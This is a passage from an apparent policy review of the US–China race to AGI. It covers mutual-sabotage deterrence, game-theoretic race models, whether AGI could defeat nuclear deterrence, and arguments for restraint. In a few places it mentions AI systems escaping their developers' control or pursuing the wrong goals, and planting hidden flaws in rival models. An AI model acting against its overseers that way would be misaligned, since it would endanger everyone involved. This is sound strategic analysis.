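Abecassis warns that a recursion might finish before anyone outside could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days or weeks, and reply that most projections are of months to years, long enough for rivals to act. If the longer estimates are right, their red line is usable but late. Abecassis would draw it much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which foreigners can observe. But that line would hold back ordinary uses of AI along with the dangerous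 ones, and would forbid much of what the United States and China are already doing.

Inspections would help a state tell when a rival has crossed any of these lines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to make its rival accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can tell when the rival has crossed the line, which requires the inspections. He says the state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that this would amount to blackmail and the rival would have every reason to resist. States might instead begin with espionage, which requires no consent, and turn to inspections once spying has shown both sides how little they can hide. Hendrycks and Khoja expect roughly this, and mention chip location checks and AI-assisted inspection of data centres as methods that states could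 adopt later.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the problem of observing rivals is larger than the original paper admits. Hendrycks and Khoja largely concede that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposals.

### Whether sabotage would work

Deterrence by denial persuades a state that an action will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that the resulting harm to itself will outweigh the gains, even if the action succeeds. MAIM is mainly a threat of denial, and Abecassis doubts that rivals could carry it out.

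Abecassis argues in the MIRI essay that developers can recover from most kinds of attack. They watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier saved version. Malware that destroys hardware is also limited. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips sit in many places under different operators, who could switch off the power once they saw an attack spreading. Abecassis does not object to force as such, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that the parties to an international moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

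According to Mazarr, the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related sites, too many for the other to hit without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sure that sabotage would fail, because computing power is still very centralised and protecting it would take a lot of time and money. He adds that China could use a subtler method, planting hidden flaws in American models or merely claiming to have done so, leaving Washington afraid to use its own AI for military purposes.

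In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but did not end them. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development altogether, though he admits that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the games' designers think sabotage can do, so they are weak evidence about real data centres. They are better evidence about how the players behave. The teams readily used covert sabotage, as Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect, and then kept racing.

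*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND about a week after the original paper, raises a different doubt about denial. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up because of the threat or carries on and is attacked. Since the two losses are about the same, the state may as well carry on and hope the rival doesn't attack.

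Suppose that success would be worth 100 points to a state, that giving up is worth nothing, and that the project has a 20% chance of surviving sabotage. If failure brings no loss beyond the project itself, racing is worth 20 points on average and the threat of sabotage does not deter the state. To make racing unattractive, failure would have to bring a further loss of more than 25 points, because a 20% chance of gaining 100 balances an 80% chance of losing 25. If success meant permanent dominance, worth say 1,000 points, the further loss would have to exceed 250. Abecassis likewise concludes that a threat that can only delay a project must become a threat of punishment to deter a determined state, and punishment carries a much greater risk of war.

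Hendrycks and Khoja have two answers. The first is that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the race. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research, and it may choose safer methods if rivals reserve their worst threats for an intelligence recursion. If it hardens its sites and refuses to talk, it at least reveals its intentions. The second answer is that states would get something in return for giving up the race. If its rival also stops, a state loses its chance of dominance but also its fear of being dominated. Giving up would then be worth much more than nothing in the arithmetic above, but only if somebody can check the rival's promise to stop, so this argument too depends on inspection.

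### Whether anyone would dare

A state that could sabotage its rival's AI might still be afraid to. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think a Chinese leader considering an attack on American data centres might choose to risk future American domination rather than nuclear war that month.

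Custom also protects data centres at present. Governments regard training an AI model as ordinary business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. When Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the description better fits the pursuit of total dominance and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence, though each government would presumably describe its own actions as self-defence.

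Rehman and colleagues worried most that the doctrine might make nervous governments too quick to act. Each side would study the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, with little chance of reading them correctly, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection applies to the race to superintelligence, which they did not create. They think states left to themselves would attack early and by miscalculation, and that agreed escalation ladders and regular talks would make this less likely.

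The two sides disagree about what states would do if nobody had proposed MAIM. Rules for sabotage can only help if states would sabotage each other anyway. But if states would mostly tolerate a rival's progress, as they have so far, a doctrine that leads them to see it as a mortal threat could create the danger it is meant to manage. Mazarr reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in these terms at present. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual contest in which spreading useful applications matters as much as having the best model.

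Delaney has tried to put numbers on the disagreement. He breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China expects that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (about 70% likely)
- given that belief, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%)
- given such attacks, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%)

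Multiplied together, these figures give about a 25% chance that MAIM accurately describes the world. They also give about a 17% chance that China mounts damaging attacks and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to end in a major war. All three figures are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney says they are less independent than the multiplication requires, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. His estimate still helps readers identify which step they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks China would steal the model to keep up, rather than attack, would put the first figure far below 70%.

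### Root's model of mutual sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Philip Root (2026) uses game theory to examine whether two rational states, the United States and China, would end up sabotaging each other. In the simplest version, they meet once and each chooses to cooperate or sabotage. Root treats this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which, whatever one state does, the other does better by choosing sabotage, although both would be better off if neither did.

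The table shows how such a game works, using illustrative payoffs rather than Root's. Each pair gives the United States' payoff first and China's second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States sabotages** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 3 points by cooperating too, but 5 by sabotaging China's project and pulling ahead. If China sabotages, the United States gets nothing by cooperating and 1 point by sabotaging too. Sabotage is the better choice in both cases, and China can reason in the same way. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. This is an equilibrium because neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Root's result is similar, in that mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but rational players choose mutual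 sabotage.

Root then adds three complications: the arrival of "wonder weapons" through AGI, repeated encounters between the two states, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. He finds that each makes the competition worse.

In the textbook version, repeating the game often makes cooperation possible. Suppose that each state cooperates until the other sabotages it, and then sabotages in every later round. In the game above, a state that sabotages first gets 5 points instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. If it values each round at more than half as much as the one before, the later losses outweigh the gain and both states keep cooperating.

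A wonder weapon changes this calculation. If pulling ahead were worth 11 points instead of 5, the state would gain 8 points by breaking the peace, and the peace would hold only if the state valued each round at least 80% as much as the one before. If the weapon left the victim unable to retaliate, the state would have no later losses to fear and would break the peace however much it valued future rounds.

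Root's last extension adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both players, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of the technology. These could create conditions for cooperation. Suppose that, in the original table, the risk of catastrophe from any sabotage lowers each state's payoff by 3 points. A lone saboteur now gets 2 points, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating with a cooperative rival. But if the rival chooses sabotage, hitting back is still better than submitting, with a payoff of minus 2 points rather than minus 3. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both sabotage. Each state will cooperate if it is confident that the other will, so inspection becomes valuable. The model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute gave a broadly similar result.

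Root's model only partly supports the argument Hendrycks and his co-authors make in *Superintelligence Strategy*. In both, rational rivals may well sabotage each other. But in the model, sabotage is the betrayal that leaves everyone worse off, while *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to keep states from betraying one another. The model cannot represent such a threat because its players meet only once and choose at the same moment, so neither sees what the other has done before acting. Whether the threat could keep the peace depends on what rivals can observe and how quickly they can respond, which are the points critics challenge most.

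### When the leader already has AGI

A state that has AGI but not yet superintelligence has arguably just reached the point at which rivals would try to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose attacking a state if it begins an intelligence recursion, rather than for having AGI. However, an AGI that can do the work of AI researchers is all the state needs to begin one. Rivals would know this, so they would watch for any sign that the leader was using its AGI for AI research, and they would have to do so with the poor visibility that Arnold and Abecassis describe.

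Rivals would have time to protest, sabotage and negotiate if the transition to superintelligence took a year or two, but if it took weeks, they might learn of it only after it was over. Mazarr adds that a state which reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could prevent them from striking at all. They would then lose their deterrent when they needed it most. A rival that foresaw this would want to act while it still could, perhaps on thin evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing the leader's best models.

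At this stage, a rival could steal the leader's model instead of sabotaging its project. In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the original paper argued that stealing model weights is itself a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would also be much less likely than a missile strike to start a war. A rival with a copy of the leader's model has less reason to fear conquest. But theft doesn't resolve the other original fear, loss of control, because two projects might then lose control of their systems instead of one.

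Under MAIM, the leader would have to reassure its rivals by leaving its projects open to their inspection and, in the last resort, to their attacks. Delaney writes that a government that accepted this idea might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. It might also forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign spies could see what it was doing and foreign hackers could stop it without missiles. Aschenbrenner's programme requires the reverse. Anthropic's decision to delay a model to protect its weights better also conflicts in part with MAIM, because security that keeps out thieves also keeps out the spies who might reassure Beijing.

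A leader that rejected MAIM could harden its data centres, spread its computing over many sites and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Protection on that scale takes years, so a state that waited until it had AGI would be building its defences when rivals were most afraid of what it was doing behind them. Under MAIM, rivals would see the construction itself as a sign of a bid for dominance. A state that wanted to protect its sites without alarming rivals would do better to start early, when it could still plausibly say it was guarding against criminals and terrorists.

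Other RAND researchers want to lower the stakes of the whole period. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr would add a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI. He is willing to rule out such attacks because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is right, the leader will never reach a point at which it can dominate everyone else, so its rivals will never face a last chance to stop it.

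## The case that AGI would not bring lasting dominance

The political scientist James Fearon also doubts that a leading state could dominate everyone else, but unlike Mazarr he does not rely on superintelligence arriving slowly. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with well-hidden nuclear weapons would remain too dangerous to invade, however capable its opponent's AI became, up to and including superintelligence. If he is right, a decisive strategic advantage over China, Russia or the United States is out of reach, and states have much less reason to race for one or to sabotage a rival that does.

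### What nuclear weapons changed

Fearon starts from a point that the strategist Thomas Schelling made in the 1960s. Armies once had to defeat an enemy's forces before they could devastate its population. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing, so its survival depends much less on the size of its army and economy.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. It has about 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has been unable to make the Kim family stop building them.

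Fearon compares great-power war before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state fighting for its survival can accept more risk than a stronger state that has less at stake. AGI might make the leader far richer and its army far better, but those advantages would not help it win a contest over who will accept more risk. To avoid that contest, the leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a near-perfect defence against whatever the rival launched.

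### Why some warheads would get through

A disarming strike has to destroy missile submarines, missile-carrying lorries, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Fearon accepts that AGI could greatly improve the search for them. But thousands of sensors, missiles and people would still have to work as planned, in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real target. AGI might produce better simulations, but these would rest on guesses about what the defender was hiding, and nobody could tell whether the forecasts were reliable. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine so many sensor readings into one reliable picture, and that defenders can always make the problem harder with decoys.

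Suppose the defender expects 200 of its warheads to survive an ordinary attack. Even an AGI-guided strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave ten, enough to destroy several of the attacker's largest cities. A strike that destroyed 99% would leave two. To have a 95% chance of leaving none, the attacker would have to destroy each warhead with a probability of about 99.97%, assuming that each success or failure is independent of the others. In practice, one flaw in the targeting software could spare a whole class of submarine. Delaney considers an early superintelligence that uses a swarm of miniature drones to block missile launchers with small explosions, and expects that dozens of warheads might still be usable afterwards.

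An attacker could disable the command systems through which leaders order nuclear strikes, without attacking the warheads themselves. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, because the defender would repair its systems unless bombing or a change of government followed quickly. Nuclear powers already keep much of this equipment disconnected from outside networks and could isolate it more strictly. They could also protect radio orders with strong encryption and with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold.

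A missile shield that stopped 95% of 200 nuclear warheads would also let ten through. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring "impenetrable missile defense". Fearon answers that hypersonic missiles can change course at random and that cheap decoys multiply the number of targets. Even a perfect shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by another route. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile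 submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

People who believe AGI would be decisive can always reply that it would solve these problems too, for example by detecting every smuggled bomb. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. He thinks it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as break the laws of physics or predict a general's coin toss in a private room. He makes one exception to his conclusion, for an AGI that could control people's minds, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

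### What the nuclear argument protects

A leader with AGI would therefore have limited power to coerce another nuclear state. If Washington used AGI to threaten something Beijing considered vital, Beijing could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war, as it could today. AGI might give Washington new ways to hurt China's population from a distance, but the two countries can already hurt each other almost without limit.

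Nuclear deterrence is weaker when the stakes are lower. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would have no comparable protection. The leading state could therefore gain a great deal from AGI without being able to conquer its main rival.

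Even if the argument is right, rivals would also still have reason to fear that a leader could lose control of its AI, because warheads cannot deter an accident. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that might threaten security by pursuing their own goals. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda that destroys trust within a society.

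Fearon admits that states might preserve deterrence against better first-strike technology by making costly and dangerous changes to their forces. His more alarming examples include rivals hiding nuclear bombs in each other's cities, which would preserve mutual vulnerability but would be dangerous.

### How an AI lead might defeat deterrence

Military planners have long considered a counterforce attack, in which a state uses its nuclear weapons to cripple its enemy's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) revisits the subject in light of AI. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes the most detailed technical case, and concludes that an attacker could break out of mutual deterrence within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

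The scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and does not require superintelligence. AI agents do most programming and routine office work and speed up engineering design. The attacker needs satellites that can track launchers, more accurate missiles and a large missile defence. These all use known technologies that are now too slow or expensive to deploy in sufficient numbers. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of each unit by orders of magnitude, and thinks only the United States and China could attempt the plan.

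The attack comes without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. Most of the other targets are also in known places, such as silos, ports and airfields, so the attacker has to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles from its own submarines near the enemy's coast, or weapons from orbit, can reach inland targets in under ten minutes. The enemy's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response, and cyberattacks or a strike on the leaders themselves could delay them further. Missile defence then has to stop any missiles the enemy still launches.

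Combining a first strike with missile defense makes the plan more plausible than either part would be alone. Pimpale puts the present American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Against 200 warheads, it would stop about 24 on average. If a first strike had already reduced the 200 to ten, the defender could fire four interceptors at each and would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping all ten. With eight interceptors per warhead, the chance would rise to about 98%. These figures assume that the shots are independent, that there are no decoys and that every warhead arrives by missile. Pimpale wants a much larger margin, with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, and believes that a superpower could afford them if AI lowered the cost.

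The idea has some historical support. According to Pimpale, the United States could briefly have disarmed the Soviet Union in the 1950s. In 1983, a secret American study found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. At the time, the US Navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale points out that this would make an attack easier for leaders to contemplate, though no easier technically.

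The plan depends heavily on surprise. A rival could hardly overlook 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and with warning it could send its mobile launchers onto the roads and more submarines to sea. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space, but accepts that spies could expose the scheme. The attacker could instead build everything openly and hope that the rival gives in without a fight, but the rival would then have years to dig tunnels, make decoys and expand its arsenal.

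The attacker also has to stay ahead. Pimpale puts the present American lead at about seven months. If the gap remained that size, the rival would have AI as good as the attacker's starting AI for 17 to 53 months of the two to five years the attacker needs. Pimpale argues that AI would speed up its own development and widen the lead, so that the attacker could overcome each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next. But both sides would still have to build and test hardware, and Pimpale concedes that experiments would eventually become the bottleneck, however good the AI.

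Allies complicate the plan further, because an attacker that struck the United States might also have to disarm Britain and France. Pimpale assesses only the attack's technical feasibility, not its politics, and the analysis is qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret. It does expose a weakness in Fearon's case, which mostly treats the strike and the defence separately. An attacker that combined them and was willing to lose a city or two would not need either to be perfect. But the gradual weakening of deterrence that Pimpale describes depends on a large lead and a rival slow to react, so a state only months ahead could not count on it.

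### From better technology to more power

A leading state would have many uses for AGI that stop short of nuclear war. Stokes, in his CNAS report, proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- loss of control over AI, or AI that pursues the wrong goals, on a large scale
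- the political effects that follow from the technology

Stokes argues that in every case a state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks, and AGI would have to do them well and cheaply enough to be worth using. He warns that it might sometimes prove impossible to turn the technology into power at all.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that two advantages AGI might bring, better decisions and faster ones, are both worth less in war than they seem.

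Better decisions matter less because a sensible enemy is unpredictable. Suppose an army can attack through a northern or a southern pass, and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker chooses by tossing a coin, even the most intelligent defender will guess wrong half the time. An AGI might notice the troops moving before a human general did, but it could not know the attacker's choice before it was made. Weisiger adds that some of the most brilliant victories were gambles. Germany defeated France in 1940 by sending its main force through the Ardennes, where French and British troops could have cut it off if their generals had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

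Weisiger also expects the first military AGI to have blind spots. Current AI solves hard problems and then makes basic errors of reasoning, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to find and exploit such errors. In land warfare, a well-prepared defender spreads out, hides and gives up territory to gain time. An AGI could find the way through such defences that minimises losses, but the attacker could still lose a great many lives and machines.

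Speed looks more promising, and Weisiger accepts that fast-moving drone swarms or a fully visible battlefield would be a real advantage. But enemies adapt, as in Ukraine, where both sides have answered drones with electronic jamming and simple nets. Any system that gave one side a clear advantage would become the other side's main target, so the leader would have to keep replacing its losses, and its factories might then limit it more than its software. Weisiger also notes that armies would gain many of the benefits of speed from AI that falls well short of AGI, so reaching AGI first would add less.

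The industrial limit might not last. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect could be on arms production, if one state used it to make its factories radically more efficient and could then replace its losses more easily than its rival. But he doubts that clever designs would be enough, because people in companies, ministries and armed forces, often with conflicting interests, would have to make thousands of small decisions to put them into use. This would slow the leader down and give its rivals time. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, the research centre at the US military academy at West Point, grants that superintelligence might produce a weapon that overwhelms every enemy system, but warns that comparing AI with the atomic bomb may exaggerate how immediate AI's effects would be.

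Even a decisive victory might not give the leader what it wanted. The United States quickly defeated the armies of Iraq and the Taliban, but could not impose the governments it preferred. Weisiger argues that more military capacity would not have changed this, and that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. He concludes that a leader that somehow gained a nuclear monopoly might still have trouble getting its way in ordinary disputes.

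Persuasive AI may not overcome this resistance. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* identifies information as the area in which AGI could transform international security most acutely, but Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests. An occupied population might resist more if it suspected that AGI had written the propaganda. Fearon also expects more division and distrust, and considers it fanciful that AGI could quickly persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. A leading state could use this division to weaken an enemy, since a divided society finds it harder to act together, but governing the country would be more difficult.

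### Why a later adopter might gain more

Economic growth is probably the best hope for a leading state that wants lasting dominance. Another RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself and lasts. Fearon's argument is weaker against an economic lead, because nuclear weapons can protect China from invasion but cannot keep its companies from losing their markets.

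*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, by the RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026), gives a reason to think that an economic lead might not last. It argues that what counts is AI's benefit minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will have accidents whatever safety devices their operators install. Because AI agents act fast and unpredictably, and companies are adding them to already complex systems, Jackson expects damaging incidents to become a normal part of economic life.

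Jackson describes four possible worlds, ranging from one where AI's benefits far exceed its costs to one where the costs are close to catastrophic. In the two middle worlds, benefits and costs are nearly equal. He imagines a winner that gets advanced AI first and a runner-up that gets it later but suffers 5% less damage because it is better at preventing and containing incidents. In both middle worlds, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner.

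A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the winner loses 90 a year to incidents, for a net gain of 10. The runner-up starts two years later but loses 5% less to incidents, or 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year. Its total gain catches up with the winner's about four and a half years after it starts. If the winner instead loses 102 a year to incidents, it has a net loss of 2 a year, while the runner-up gains about 3.

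The result depends on the high cost of incidents. If they cost the winner only 40 a year, a 5% saving would be worth 2, and the runner-up would need 60 years to catch up. Jackson himself says that managing risk matters less in the better worlds. His illustration also keeps each country's costs constant, whereas a winner could reduce them by learning from its mistakes. And it omits rivals' main worry, that the winner would use its early AI to build better AI and so increase its benefits every year.

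Later adopters have other advantages, however. They can learn from the first country's mistakes and don't have to recover the cost of getting there first, which already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the United States. Jackson expects competitors to gain access to the technology before long, which would limit how much the winner could earn while it had no competition. In the worst scenarios, accidents would spread across borders, so even a country that had stayed out of the race would have to protect itself.

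Jackson found that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's latest five-year plan treats the ability to manage AI risk as a source of national advantage, although both discuss the risks. Frelinger and Mueller come closer to his view with their plan to ride out the transition to AGI. Jackson's argument also counts against trying to hold the lead by moving as fast as possible, because a country that cut corners to arrive first could lose its advantage through its own accidents, even without sabotage by its rivals.

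### What leaders believe

Mueller thinks stability depends more on what leaders believe AGI can do than on what it can actually do. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could ever guide a disarming first strike, Chinese leaders who believed the United States was about to gain that ability would still have a reason to attack American AI projects first. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a state in this position could feel it had no choice.

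Mueller compares how leaders in Beijing might think to how Japan's leaders thought in 1941, when they believed time was against them and began a war they went on to lose. Japan's leaders needed to believe only that waiting would be worse, not that their chances were good. A Chinese government that expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might make the same calculation, even if the defeat would have been much less decisive than it feared.

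Fearon's argument is therefore less reassuring in practice. A Chinese planner who gives Pimpale's scenario one chance in ten can't ignore it, because the possible loss is so great. The planner might recommend more warheads, more submarines at sea, or orders to launch as soon as radar detects incoming missiles. American officials could mistake these precautions for preparations to attack. Fearon thinks the leading state is unlikely to start a nuclear war outside a crisis, even if its AI has improved its odds. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

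Mueller does not think that war is likely, because deterrence usually works and leaders tend to avoid gambles that they recognise as large. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. Weisiger similarly argues that pursuing military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about how soon it will matter. But in Mueller's reading of history, even clever leaders with fairly good information have started major wars through poor decisions.

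He advises a country that leads the race not to oversell what AGI could do to its rivals. This is difficult for the United States because companies shape opinion about AGI more than the government does, and they attract investors by promising that AGI will change everything. By September 2026 the president and his Treasury secretary were themselves describing the race as decisive.

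## The case for reassuring rivals or forgoing dominance

Officials who call the race decisive usually conclude that their country has to win it, but some researchers who accept that premise argue that states should agree not to race. They reason that if superintelligence could overpower other states, a race to build it would endanger everyone who took part, including the winner. Other researchers think one state may pull ahead anyway, and ask how it could convince its rivals that it would leave them alone, a strategy they call restraint.

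### Why a race could defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who shares two assumptions made by supporters of a race to superintelligence should oppose the race. The first is that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments will understand this and put their own survival first. The paper does not defend either assumption.

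On these assumptions, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the leader finishes its project. The rival might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that governments understand superintelligence. It might also hold back if it didn't know about the project, but a project of this size would be very hard to hide. Or it might hold back because it expects to win the race itself, in which case the leader can't be confident of winning.

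Even if the leading state avoided war, it could lose control of its AI, and a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control.

Even a system that obeyed its owners would give them enormous power over their own citizens. Katzke and Futerman expect this to undermine the liberal democracy that an American project would claim to defend, especially if the government built the system quickly and in secret. A state has to survive all three dangers to win. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 51% chance of surviving all three.

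This argument doesn't apply to people who want a lead for more modest reasons, such as economic growth. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its designers intend, would remove only some of the danger of a race. An aligned system could still serve a dictator, frighten a rival into war or disrupt society faster than institutions could adapt. People might also hand over so many decisions to obedient AI that they gradually lost their influence. Dealing with these risks takes laws, treaties and public debate, which governments cannot speed up at will.

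Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that a race would make safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of testing whether a model has become too dangerous to develop further or release, and the results help only if developers can risk stopping. A race also leaves less time for research, since if it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Aschenbrenner would answer that a state with a long lead can risk stopping, but speeding up to get that lead gives its rival a reason to speed up too.

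### Whether China is racing

The case for racing to superintelligence is much weaker if no rival is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to it. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and companies tied to the United States had almost entirely constructed the narrative of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions.

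China's public behaviour fits Lohn's testimony that Chinese companies care more about reaching users than about self-improving AGI, though it is weak evidence about what China may be doing in secret. If Lohn is right, American talk of a race could help push China to compete for self-improving AGI.

Rendall and colleagues also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards. Even if China did not attack first, Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. The plan would also work only if the American government still wanted safety rules once it had won. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since in their view it has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about alignment.

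A race also lets the least cautious developer decide for everyone. Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to launch the same dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they judge independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one will launch it. The real number of developers may be much larger. Rendall and colleagues report that Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries in 2020, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

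These figures also make it harder to forgo superintelligence by treaty. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind the other 35 countries. Rendall and colleagues also expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They therefore put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which could help even if attempts to limit AI fail, because whoever deployed superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it.

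### RAND's model of the race

A government that agrees with all this might still race if it expects its rival to. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when racing would be rational. Unlike Root's model of sabotage, theirs is about speed. Two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety.

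One country will develop AGI first and receive a payoff of A. The other will adopt the technology later and receive B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, c is subtracted from both countries' payoffs to account for the added risk of misuse, loss of control or conflict. The table shows one country's expected payoff for each pair of choices.

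| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps to the baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating is the better choice when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. If the rival accelerates, both countries incur c whatever this one does, so this country should accelerate too as long as A is greater than B. When the inequality holds, accelerating is therefore the better choice whether or not the rival does, and the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When c is larger than the left side, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers the baseline if it trusts the other to choose it.

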